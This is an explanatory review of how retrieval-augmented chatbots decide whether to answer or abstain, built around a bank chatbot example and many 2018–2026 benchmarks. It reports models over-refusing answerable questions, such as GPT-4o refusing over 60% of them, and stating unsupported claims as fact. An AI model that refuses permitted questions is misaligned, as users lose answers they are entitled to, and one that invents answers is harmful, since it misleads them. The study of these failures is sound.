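# When retrieved evidence is insufficient: answerability, abstention and hallucination in retrieval-augmented chatbots

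## How a retrieval-augmented chatbot answers, and its options when the passages fall short

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages fetched from a document collection, and produces an answer. A passage is a chunk of a document, typically a few hundred words long. Companies use RAG for chatbots that answer from their own product pages, manuals or policies, which a general-purpose model's training data either lacks or includes only in an older version. The information a user wants may be missing from the collection, or the search may fail to find it. The chatbot must then decide whether to answer.

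Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words. In one experiment, they asked the system who held 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, using a Wikipedia index from each date. The system named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the index from the matching year, and at most 12% with the index from the wrong year. Switching indexes did not require retraining the model, which makes the technique attractive to businesses. A bank that changes a fee, for example, only has to update a web page.

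### One turn, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a bank chatbot about the fee for withdrawing cash abroad with the bank's card. The search returns a price list showing a 2% fee, and the chatbot answers "2%". The customer then types, "and is there a daily limit?" Real systems follow the steps described next.

Before any customer asks a question, the bank splits its documents into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages that are too short cannot answer certain questions, while longer ones can bring irrelevant text into the answer (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024, *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*). *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), an IBM benchmark of multi-turn conversations, has a typical setup, with overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token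 is a word or a piece of one). The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate a statement from its context.

The follow-up question is useless as a search query because it mentions neither cash nor foreign countries. A language model therefore uses the earlier turns to rewrite it as something like "What is the daily limit for cash withdrawals abroad?" Katsis and colleagues found that searching with the whole conversation often returned the same passages repeatedly. Searching with the last message alone worked better, and the rewritten question beat the last message with all three retrievers they tested. But if the rewriter drops the word "abroad", every later step works on a different question.

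The retriever then ranks the passages by how well they match the rewritten question. Some retrievers match words, some compare embeddings, and many combine the two. Larger systems rank in several rounds, starting with a method that needs little compute and using more demanding ones on the few passages that remain. Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026), in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, describe such a system, which they entered in a research competition on multi-turn RAG. Its first search picks 1,000 passages from the collection, and a second model cuts these to 20. GPT-4.1 then reranks the 20 using the full conversation, which restores details that the rewriting may have lost, and keeps the best ten. The top five, the conversation and an instruction make up the prompt, the text from which the answering model writes the reply.

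In the bank's case, the five passages might include the price list again, a page on blocking a lost card while travelling, and a page with a daily limit of €500 for withdrawals at home. None of them gives a limit for withdrawals abroad, and the search does not report that this limit is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when a page is absent. A semantic search always returns its top passages, even when the answer is not in the index.

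### Why a model can answer without support

Besides the retrieved passages, a model can draw on what researchers call parametric knowledge, the large amount of factual information it learned in training and stores in its weights. This knowledge can be useful when retrieval fails. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from Google users for which no retrieved document contained the answer. For a bank, parametric knowledge is more of a hazard, because what a model has learned about cards in general may come from other banks or from last year's terms.

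A model can still produce an answer when the limit is missing from the passages because of how it generates text. It chooses each token *yᵢ* according to a probability that Lewis and colleagues write as *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *z*, *y₁* … *yᵢ₋₁*), where *x* is the question, *z* a retrieved passage and *y₁* … *yᵢ₋₁* the reply so far. The passage shifts the probabilities, but the formula does not test whether *z* contains the answer. Even when the answer is missing, the model has a probability for every possible next token. Training can make "I do not have that information" the most likely continuation. Without that tendency, the model can produce "the limit is €300" as fluently as a true sentence.

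In *DeclineCraft*, a benchmark built on the video game *Minecraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is 4. The game's wiki documented the item only from July 2025, after the cutoff date of the researchers' document collection, so the retrieved pages covered leather, iron, gold and diamond armor but not copper. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 when it had no passages, but said it lacked the answer when it was given them.

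The 0 and the 8 are both hallucinations, meaning claims stated as fact that the passages do not support. (Some studies use the word for any wrong answer.) Early dialogue researchers expected retrieval to remove most hallucinations. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, had experts rate replies in conversations about Wikipedia topics. Without retrieval, 68.2% of one model's replies contained a factual error. With retrieval, the share fell to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. But in the best design, retrieving 25 documents instead of five raised the rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. People had written these conversations with Wikipedia articles at hand, so the collection usually held something relevant.

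Thakur and colleagues tested the harder case, using 300 questions whose answers appeared only after the collection's cut-off date. They ran 27 models, some of them in two settings. On average, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer in 17.1% of cases without retrieval and 56.4% with a single search. The 2021 expectation was therefore right about the direction of the effect, since even irrelevant passages seem to help a model recognize that it lacks the answer. With a single search, however, the models still gave an unsupported answer or an unsupported denial in more than four in ten cases on average.

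### Five possible moves

A system that has received the bank's five passages can do one of five things.

| Move | What the bank's chatbot would reply or do |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Yes, you can withdraw up to €500 a day." |
| Answer in part | "At home the limit is €500 a day. I have no figure for withdrawals abroad." |
| Ask | "Which of our cards do you have?" |
| Search again | Send a new query, such as "foreign cash machine maximum per day", then decide again |
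| Abstain | "I do not have information on a daily limit for withdrawals abroad." |

The plain answer is the worst option because it applies the domestic limit to a customer asking about a trip, even though every word comes from a genuine bank document. The partial answer is probably the most helpful reply the passages allow, provided it keeps the domestic and foreign cases separate. A clarifying question makes sense when it is unclear what the user wants. In *MTRAG-UN*, a successor to the IBM benchmark that includes a collection of real bank web pages, Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) expect a chatbot in that situation to point out the missing detail or list the options rather than say "I don't know". Here, asking about the card would help only if a passage gave foreign limits for each card, and none does.

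Abstention means declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient. It is appropriate when the passages do not contain the answer and another search is unlikely to find it. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) note in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* that the choice between answering and abstaining comes up often in conversation, because follow-up questions leave out a lot and the first search often misses.

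A chatbot can make two opposite errors: over-answering, which is answering when it should abstain, and over-refusal, which is abstaining when it could have answered. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example of over-answering in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their system was asked how much a company had raised through financing in December 2018. The passages covered the company's year but not its fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The bank's chatbot would make the same mistake if it told the customer that no limit applies abroad. Over-refusal is also a failure, because a chatbot that withholds the 2% fee when the price list is in its prompt is of little use.

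The simplest way to steer the decision is through the prompt. Rosenthal and colleagues instruct the model to base its reply on the documents, to say that it lacks specific information if the documents contain no answer, and to tell the user when a question needs clarification. Lupart and colleagues tell the model only to answer the last question from the documents. Their system ranked second of 38 in retrieval but 20th of 29 in complete answers, a gap they attribute mainly to making no provision for unanswerable questions. Its replies mostly kept to the passages but often didn't say when information was missing.

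An instruction to abstain is also not enough to make models decline the right questions. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" whenever the documents lacked the answer, and gave each one 300 questions with sufficient context (passages that allow a plausible answer) and 300 without. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined, and refused up to 29.7% of those they could have answered. Phi-4, the most cautious about missing evidence, still answered 40.0% of the first group and refused 18.3% of the second, while the tiny SmolLM2-135M hardly ever refused anything. The largest of the 12 has 32 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so these rates don't show how the strongest current systems would perform.

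### Three causes of missing evidence

Which move is best also depends on why the evidence is missing. For the bank there are three possibilities.

The limit may be in a document that the retriever missed. Barnett and colleagues list this as a failure point, where the collection contains the answer but its passage ranks too low to reach the prompt. A common reason is that the document was split in the wrong place. In one case from Leung and colleagues, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, but the passage with the answer used only the words "the country", so the retriever gave it a low score. Banks have the further problem that their pages resemble one another. On the banking pages in MTRAG-UN, the top five results contained on average 32% of the relevant passages, against 52% on the older collections. Rosenthal and colleagues suspect that this is partly because several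 companies have near-identical pages on accounts and card offers. Even when the retriever misses a passage, another one may contain the same fact. When Kochergin and Konovalov had a language model check search results that lacked the expected document, it found the answer in 28% of them with the weakest retriever and in 72% with the strongest.

Alternatively, the collection may lack the information. For example, the bank may publish its foreign limits only in a contract that nobody has indexed, so no search of the collection will find them.

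The question may also have no answer anywhere. If each foreign cash machine sets its own withdrawal limit, for example, there is no single daily limit for the chatbot to find.

All three occur in practice. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined by hand 800 questions that annotators had marked as unanswerable from a given Wikipedia page. Among the questions from English-speaking Google users, 119 asked for a simple fact that was available elsewhere. For 26 of these, the answer was on a different Wikipedia page, so a better search of the same collection would have found it. For about three quarters, it was only outside Wikipedia. Among the Bengali questions, 27 of 40 answers were on other Wikipedia pages, so the mix depends heavily on the collection and the search engine. A few questions had no answer that anyone could find. For one about the father of a Bangladeshi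 scientist, an extensive search turned up no supporting document. Others rested on a false premise, such as which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 (none did). Many more, 38% of the English set, were too vague to have a definite answer, and in those cases it makes sense for the chatbot to ask the user what they mean.

Searching again helps only when the first search missed the relevant passage. The chatbot cannot easily distinguish that case from the others, because in all of them the search returns five related passages, none of which gives the foreign limit. Searching again can also reduce correct abstention. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two further searches whenever they judged the passages insufficient. Accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. In one case, a model correctly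 abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment does not separate the effect of the new queries from that of the additional text.

The kind of search may affect how a chatbot responds when the evidence is missing. For *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), researchers removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets and compared two systems that could search repeatedly. The system that set explicit conditions on the words a passage had to contain refused 82.8% of the questions and gave unsupported wrong answers to 8.3%. The other, which also searched by meaning, refused 76.7% and gave unsupported wrong answers to 12.8%. The researchers' explanation is that a search with strict word conditions can visibly fail. If none of the bank's pages contains both "abroad" and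 "daily limit", and several rewordings fail as well, the chatbot has some reason to think the information is not there, which it would not have if the search had returned five loosely related pages.

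## What it means for passages to support an answer

The bank's passages clearly don't give the limit for withdrawals abroad. Other cases are harder to judge, and researchers use different standards for support, so the same reply can count as correct on one benchmark and as an error on another.

A question is answerable from a set of passages if they contain the information needed to work out a complete answer, including any intermediate facts. Chen and colleagues define their detector's task in much the same way, and illustrate it by asking when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969. Neither passage is enough alone, but together they answer the question. Replacing the second passage with one about an award the film won in 2019 makes the question unanswerable, even though both passages concern the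 film and one contains a year. The original two passages would also be insufficient if the user asked where the director was born.

Answerability is easy to confuse with four other properties.

| Property | What it requires | How it can differ from answerability at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | The passage is about the subject of the question | The page on blocking a lost card while travelling concerns cards abroad but gives no limit |
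| Presence of the answer string | The words of the correct answer appear in the passage | If the limit abroad also happens to be €500, the page on domestic withdrawals contains "€500" without answering the question |
| Entailment of a known answer | The passages support one particular answer that someone has supplied | A page gives €300 as the limit abroad, but the answer key has €500. The page answers the question without supporting the key |
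| Truth | The answer is correct | A page with a misprint answers the question wrongly |

Some researchers judge passages sufficient if they contain the answer string, because a program can check this with little computation. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared this shortcut with human judgments on 115 difficult cases and found that they agreed in 81%. The string search missed about a quarter of the cases in which the passages were sufficient, and 13% of the cases it accepted were insufficient. In MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, Chen and colleagues found 1,796 pairs in which both the sufficient and the insufficient passages contained the answer string.

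### Relevance without an answer: SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford University, asks a system to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. In the first version, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraphs.

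Crowdworkers wrote up to five unanswerable questions per paragraph, using real SQuAD questions as inspiration. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph so that a system couldn't detect the unanswerable ones by counting shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. Otherwise a system could have ruled out an answer just because, for instance, the question asked for a company and the paragraph named none. One paragraph on American wildlife law mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. The paragraph doesn't name the treaty, but a careless reader could mistake the nearby name of the Act for the answer.

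Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions by hand. In 21, the writer had swapped a name, number or date, for example asking about the fourth assessment report on sea levels when the paragraph covered the third. Another 20 relied on an antonym and 9 on a negation. Seven were actually answerable, so the labels contain some errors.

The best system in the study had an F1 score of 85.8 on the first version of SQuAD, against 91.2 for people. F1 measures the word overlap between a system's answer and the reference answer, and on unanswerable questions only abstaining earns points. After training on SQuAD 2.0, the same type of system scored 66.3 on it, against 89.5 for people. A program that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

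Much of the difficulty came from how the crowdworkers wrote the questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues instead made unanswerable examples by pairing existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, the system scored 83.0, compared with 67.6 on the equivalent SQuAD 2.0 questions. About half of the wrong answers to the crowdworkers' questions, from both people and systems, exactly matched the plausible answers the crowdworkers had marked.

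Those systems are long obsolete, but Chen and colleagues showed the same gap between relevance and answerability in 2026. They paired an answerable question with an unanswerable one for the same SQuAD passage and counted how many of each question's words appeared in the passage. When the unanswerable question was unrelated to the passage, this count favored the answerable one in 99.3% of pairs. When crowdworkers had written the unanswerable question, the figure fell to 57.3%, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-6 Luna, which judged directly whether the passage was sufficient, reached 79.9%. It gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and pairs that received the same verdict for both questions counted as half. Chatbots mostly face the harder case, because their retrievers have already selected the passages that look closest to the question.

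### One given answer, or any plausible answer

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a test, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), for whether passages support a reply a chatbot has given. Given a set of passages *P*, a statement *s* passes if a typical listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *s* has the meaning it would have at a specified time *t*. For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968 supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. If the chatbot replies only "he was 25 years old", the evaluator first has to spell out who "he" is and which moment the reply refers to.

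Joren and colleagues define sufficiency for a question *Q* and passages *C*, before there is a reply. The context is sufficient if and only if there is an answer *A′* that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that *A′* could be an answer to the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location as its answer.

Passages that support a particular answer to the question are sufficient, but sufficient passages may support a different answer from the one in a benchmark's key. For example, the key can concern one person and the passages another with the same name. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, a model that checked whether the passages entailed the key's answer was right in 94% of the cases it accepted, but it missed 27% of the sufficient ones.

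Joren and colleagues had a practical reason not to use an answer key. A chatbot doesn't have one when a customer asks a question, so it can use an estimate of sufficiency only if the estimate requires just the question and the passages. Labeling without a key also prevents errors in a benchmark's key from distorting the labels.

### Hard cases

In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, a passage gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother. This is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born, since a mother and her child may be born in different places. The passages become sufficient if they add that Bob's mother is called Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A reader may therefore combine facts over several steps but may not make up a missing fact.

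Another example is the question "What sport does Mia play?" The passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues count this context as sufficient because the passages distinguish the two people and answer the question for each. But the passages don't indicate which Mia the user means, so a chatbot that replies "basketball" is guessing. It should give both answers or ask the user which Mia they mean.

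The passage can also be ambiguous. If the question is which country Ali lives in, and the passage places Ali in Paris, the context is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the passages add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. This standard seems strict in the first case, since most readers would probably have said France straight away, but loose in the second, since the deduction from the train journey relies on geography that the passages don't contain. Joren and colleagues call the conclusion "almost certain", so the definition leaves open how much doubt is acceptable.

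Passages can also mention an answer without asserting it. Suppose an internal bank memo discusses what would happen if the limit abroad were €300. The figure is the right type and appears next to the right words, but the bank has not set that limit. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) treats such hypothetical statements as giving no answer, so a model should abstain.

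When a passage does not mention what a yes-or-no question is about, the omission can suggest that the answer is no, but it does not establish this. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), annotators reviewed questions that two existing datasets had labelled "yes" or "no", and marked 9% of the questions from one dataset and 13% from the other as unanswerable. One question was whether American Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, and the passage discussed the games without mentioning Australia. The bank's customer also asked a yes-or-no question, whether there is a daily limit, and the lack of any figure for withdrawals abroad is weak evidence that no limit exists.

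### When the passage is false

Suppose the bank's page gives the limit for withdrawals abroad as €5,000 instead of €500 because an employee mistyped it. The page contains a plausible answer, so it is sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. They accept this because a system with only the question and the passages has no correct answer to check the page against.

Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, go further and mark the false answer as correct. They had a language model write passages with fabricated evidence for wrong answers to about 1,000 school science questions. One passage describes wood as magnetic. The model being tested is told to use only the information in the context, and when asked why a tree branch floats on water, it gets the point only if it chooses "wood is magnetic". *Context-DPO* (2024) uses similar material and labels a reply "faithful"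 if it follows the false passage and "stubborn" if it relies on the model's memory. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) includes false passages in its training data so that a model can't succeed by relying on what it learned earlier.

A model that rejected every passage that contradicted its memory would also reject one reporting last week's change in fees, so there is a good argument for this, though it may seem perverse.

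Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, takes the opposite view. Setiawan edited passages so that they supported a wrong answer. One passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and Setiawan changed only the name, to Anne Archer. Each prompt combined an edited passage with four others that did not contain the answer. Only abstention counted as correct. Even a model that gave the true singer from memory failed, because the test was whether models detect unreliable evidence. Three small models that almost always abstained when the answer was missing answered 41.6% of these questions when told to abstain if the context was insufficient. Setiawan's explanation is that this instruction makes a model check whether the context is sufficient, and the edited context is sufficient.

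The potential harm from false passages is greatest in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments named in comparison questions and clinical trial evidence with other terms, from unknown words to toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, without caveats. Mo and colleagues conclude that models arguably put too much weight on faithfulness, which means keeping every claim within what the passages support.

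The two positions are compatible to some extent, because Joren and colleagues define a property of the passages while Setiawan judges what the system finally does. A chatbot's context can be judged sufficient even when there is reason not to trust it. But Setiawan's standard requires something that the passages can't provide, since a person who reads only the Anne Archer version has little reason to doubt it. A model could check the passages against its memory, but without passages the three models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly. Setiawan suggests agreement across passages or a second, independent search as better signals, and leaves both to future work.

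It therefore seems best to keep truth out of the definition of sufficiency and check it separately. Rashkin and colleagues do this for attribution, leaving source quality to other measures. How much checking a system needs depends on where its documents come from. A bank's chatbot can normally rely on the bank's own price list, but a system that searches the open web may retrieve pages that are wrong.

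### Conflicting and outdated passages

Setiawan cites an estimate that about 25% of contexts retrieved from the web contain conflicting information. Joren and colleagues handle such conflicts with the rule they apply to Ali in Paris, which is that a context containing several plausible answers must also provide a way to decide between them. Without this rule, two conflicting passages would meet the literal definition of sufficient context, since each offers a plausible answer. Joren and colleagues also list contradictory information as something that can make a context insufficient.

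This means that a single page with a false limit is sufficient, but if the retriever also finds the correct page, the two conflict and the context becomes insufficient. The conflict is still useful because it gives the chatbot a reason for doubt that the false page alone did not.

Ming and colleagues test conflicts with 1,500 examples. In one example, a document names the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker, another names it as William Shakespeare, and the correct reply is "conflict". *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) likewise requires a model to refuse when a company's revenue appears as both $10 million and $12 million, and to give the contradiction as its reason. It also includes milder defects that a competent model should resolve before answering. A customer would usually get more from a reply that gives both revenue figures and points out that they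 disagree, and such a reply would still keep to the passages.

Dates often resolve a conflict. If one price list applied until the end of 2025 and another applies from January 2026, a question about today's fee has a clear answer. Dates can also make a question unanswerable. In an example from Ming and colleagues, the context gives 2015 figures for Dallas commuters: 12.8% shared a car and 3.5% used public transport. The question is which group was larger in 2009. The correct reply is "unknown", although the 2015 figures make sharing a car a tempting answer.

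Answerability depends on when the user asks. The AIS test includes the time *t* because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be true in one year and false in another. Joren and colleagues give the model that judges sufficiency a date for each question. The bank's documents can likewise answer a question about the current fee in December but not in January, if the price list expires in between. An outdated page with no date is a worse problem, because it still appears to answer the question and nothing on the page shows that it is outdated.

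### Passages alone, or passages plus what the model knows

The Marseille train example and the check on false passages both require knowledge from outside the passages. Researchers disagree about whether that knowledge should count when they decide if a question is answerable.

Ming and colleagues judge answerability by the context alone. Chen and colleagues argue that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on the model reading them. This keeps the labels stable. If parametric knowledge counted, the same question could be unanswerable for one model and answerable for its successor, and benchmark builders would have to relabel their tests with every release. The rule also suits a bank that wants to trace every figure to a page. Chen and colleagues add that a model rewarded for correct answers, and for abstaining when it lacks the knowledge to answer, learns the limits of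 its own knowledge rather than how to judge the evidence.

*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* includes a test of whether a model's memory influences its decision to answer or abstain. The test uses hypothetical passages that never answer the question, so the model should always abstain. Some passages mention an answer that agrees with what the model learned in training, some mention one that contradicts it, and others concern imaginary facts. A model that relied only on the passages would abstain equally often in all three cases. If a model abstains less often when the passage agrees with its memory, that memory is affecting the decision.

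The case for including parametric knowledge is that users want correct answers. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that answers correctly whenever the passages, combined with what the model knows, contain enough information. One of their examples is a question about which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so a model could answer only if it already knew the role. Models often answer correctly in such cases, and a rule that considered only the passages would make them abstain instead.

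Readers also need some outside knowledge to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. It supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only for a reader who can add and who knows that these three films make up the trilogy. They point out that such background knowledge varies from person to person.

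Joren and colleagues write that a context may be insufficient if the question requires specialized knowledge that the context does not provide. This suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a reader can use arithmetic and common facts, such as that Marseille is in France, but cannot supply the actress's role or the bank's limit from memory. The boundary between common and specialized knowledge is still vague, so careful annotators will sometimes disagree.

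How a chatbot should reply when the passages are insufficient depends on what it is used for. A general assistant could answer from memory and tell the user so, but this would be too risky for the bank's chatbot.

### Kinds of unanswerable request

*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) argued early on that unanswerable questions should not all be treated alike. Legal experts reviewed 573 unanswerable questions that people had asked about companies' privacy policies. Of those relevant to a privacy policy, 32% were too vague or ambiguous. Of the relevant questions with clear wording, 95.7% asked about something that one could reasonably expect a privacy policy to cover but that the policy in question did not. Even without an answer to such a question, a user learns something about the company.

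*Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) presents a broader taxonomy of unanswerable requests to chatbots, with six categories. Its tool, UAEval4RAG, generates test requests in each category for any document collection.

| Category | Example from Peng and colleagues | Acceptable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | "Is a pet allowed?", with no location | Refuse, ask for clarification, or cover several readings |
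| False presupposition | When the first Disney resort in Georgia opened | Refuse, or challenge the premise and perhaps answer a corrected question |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | Refuse, ask for clarification, or point out that the request makes no sense |
| Modality-limited | A request for a photo, sent to a text-only system | Explain that the system does not support the format |
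| Safety-concerned | How to disable the seat belt warning in other people's cars | Refuse, point out the danger, or explain why the request is harmful |
| Out-of-database | How to create a social media account with a name-picking tool whose page does not cover this | Refuse, or point out that the collection lacks the information |

For the first five categories, a language model writes a request based on a randomly chosen document and then checks that it fits the category's definition. Out-of-database requests must be close to the collection's subject but have no answer in it, so the tool extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news articles on them and writes questions from those articles. It then searches the original collection and keeps a question only if the six closest passages do not contain the answer, though a lower-ranked passage still could. Three of the researchers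 reviewed samples of the generated requests and judged that 92% fit their category.

"Unanswerable" has a wider meaning here than elsewhere in the literature. Only the out-of-database category is purely about missing evidence. In the seat belt example, the retrieved page explains how to stop the warning, but the chatbot should refuse because of the possible harm. A request for a photo fails because the system cannot produce one, whatever the documents contain. It makes sense for a company testing a finished product to cover all six categories, but an average over them does not measure how well a chatbot judges its evidence.

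The categories also differed in difficulty for the models of 2024. On one document collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded acceptably to 95% of out-of-database requests and 94% of those with a false presupposition, but to only 30% of underspecified ones. The grading may explain part of the gap. Under Peng and colleagues' written criteria, refusing an underspecified request is acceptable, but the prompt for the grading model lists "I don't know" as an unacceptable reply to "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?"

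Questions with a false premise don't fit the definition of sufficient context well. If someone asks in which year of the 20th century the Battle of Agincourt took place, no passage can contain a plausible answer of the expected type, because the battle took place in 1415. But a passage that gives this date is enough for a chatbot to correct the user. Joren and colleagues excluded such questions when they applied their definition to FreshQA, a dataset that includes them.

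A correction needs support from the passages just as an answer does. In the Disney example, the retrieved passage reports no announcements or land deals that would suggest plans to build around Atlanta. Peng and colleagues conclude from this that Georgia has no Disney resort, but the passage does not strictly establish that, and a careful chatbot would report only what the passage covers. If the passages do not address the premise at all, the chatbot can only say that it has no information on the subject. Qwen3 32B got this wrong when it dismissed copper horse armor in *Minecraft* as an unrecognized item.

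Muhamed and colleagues identify six types of defect that prevent a reliable answer. Four are ambiguity, contradiction, missing information and false premises. The fifth is a granularity mismatch, where the passages have the wrong level of detail, as when a user asks for the average income in a city and the context gives only two people's salaries. The sixth is an epistemic mismatch, where the user wants an opinion or a prediction but the passages contain only facts, as when a user asks which of two paintings is more beautiful and the context gives their dimensions.

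To test models on these types, Muhamed and colleagues altered answerable questions and their passages, and asked each model either to answer or to refuse with a code for the reason. With a single document as context, the best model in their 2025 tests, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. With several documents, DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47.4%. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the necessary refusals in the single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions and identified the right reason only 54.1% of the time. A chatbot that misidentifies the reason may refuse correctly but still give an unhelpful reply, such as telling a customer "I do not have that information" when the question needed a correction.

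## Partly answerable and unclear questions

Another of the bank's customers asks the chatbot to compare two cards, the Classic and the Gold, on the fee for withdrawals abroad, the daily limit at home and travel insurance. The passages cover all three points for the Classic card but only the fee for the Gold. Neither "answerable" nor "unanswerable" describes this question well, because the passages contain most of what the customer wants to know but not enough for a complete comparison.

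Researchers who use yes-or-no labels handle such cases in opposite ways. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, passages that cover only part of a question are insufficient. *Towards Reliable and Factual Response Generation* (Lajewska and Balog, 2024) counts a question as answerable if any sentence in the passages contributes to the answer. Lajewska and Balog acknowledge that this is a simplification and suggest a three-level scale of unanswerable, partially answerable and fully answerable. Applying this scale requires specifying what a full answer contains, and they knew of no dataset for information-seeking questions that did so.

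### Counting the facts an answer needs

Researchers call the items on such a list nuggets. Lajewska and Balog use the definition "minimal, atomic units of relevant information." A complete answer to the card question must include six nuggets.

| | Classic | Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for withdrawals abroad | 2% | 1% |
| Daily limit at home | €500 | Not in the passages |
| Travel insurance | Included | Not in the passages |

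The degree of answerability is |*S*| / |*N*|, where *N* is the set of nuggets that a full answer needs and *S* is the subset that the passages supply. Here it is 4/6, or about 67%. The value is 1 for a fully answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one.

The count doesn't show which facts can be compared. With these four nuggets, the customer can compare the cards only on the fee. If the passages gave the fee and the limit for both cards but nothing about insurance, the count would still be four, but the customer could compare the cards on both. The nuggets may also differ in importance, since a customer about to go skiing may care only about the insurance.

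*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) applies a similar count to medical questions. For each statement that a good answer must contain, researchers checked whether any of the top 16 retrieved passages supported it. When a passage did, retrieval raised the completeness score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 68.2% to 71.7% if the reply cited the passage, but lowered it from 65.3% to 60.6% if the reply did not. A reply can therefore be incomplete even when the retriever found everything it needed.

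Counting the relevant documents a search finds is easier than counting facts, but less precise. *The RAT* (2026) distinguishes searches that find none, some or all of the relevant documents. On HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, up to 56% of searches found only some of them. Models abstained less and answered correctly more often as the search results improved. Some models could answer with only some of the relevant documents, partly because the dataset does not record which documents are enough on their own.

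### Four replies to the card question

The chatbot has four main options.

| Reply | What the customer learns | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal: "I do not have that information." | Nothing, although the passages contain four of the six facts | The customer may think that the bank publishes nothing about these cards |
| Silent partial answer: "The Gold card charges 1% for withdrawals abroad and the Classic card 2%. The Classic card has a daily limit of €500 and includes travel insurance." | Four facts | The Gold card may seem to have no limit and no insurance |
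| Partial answer that names the gap: the same text, plus "I found no limit or insurance terms for the Gold card." | Four facts, and which two are missing | Little, unless the customer takes this to mean that no such terms exist |
| Second search for the Gold card's limit and insurance | Up to six facts, after a longer wait | The search may return the terms of a similar card, such as a business version |

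The silent partial answer is faithful, because the passages support every claim in it, but it can still mislead. The customer asked about insurance for both cards and will probably expect the chatbot to mention the Gold card's insurance if there is any. A customer who reads only that the Classic card includes insurance may choose the Classic for that reason. A faithfulness check won't catch this, because it covers only the claims in the reply, not what a reader will conclude from an omission.

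Some automatic checks even favor replies that don't mention missing information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) scored 20 replies with RAGAS, a common measure of faithfulness. None received full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS treats any statement not in the passages as unsupported, including "I don't have that information".

A second search may retrieve the Gold card's terms, although Thakur and colleagues found that further searches made the models they tested worse at abstaining. If the search fails, the chatbot still has to choose one of the other three replies, and the safest seems to be saying what information is missing.

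### What models do with the missing parts

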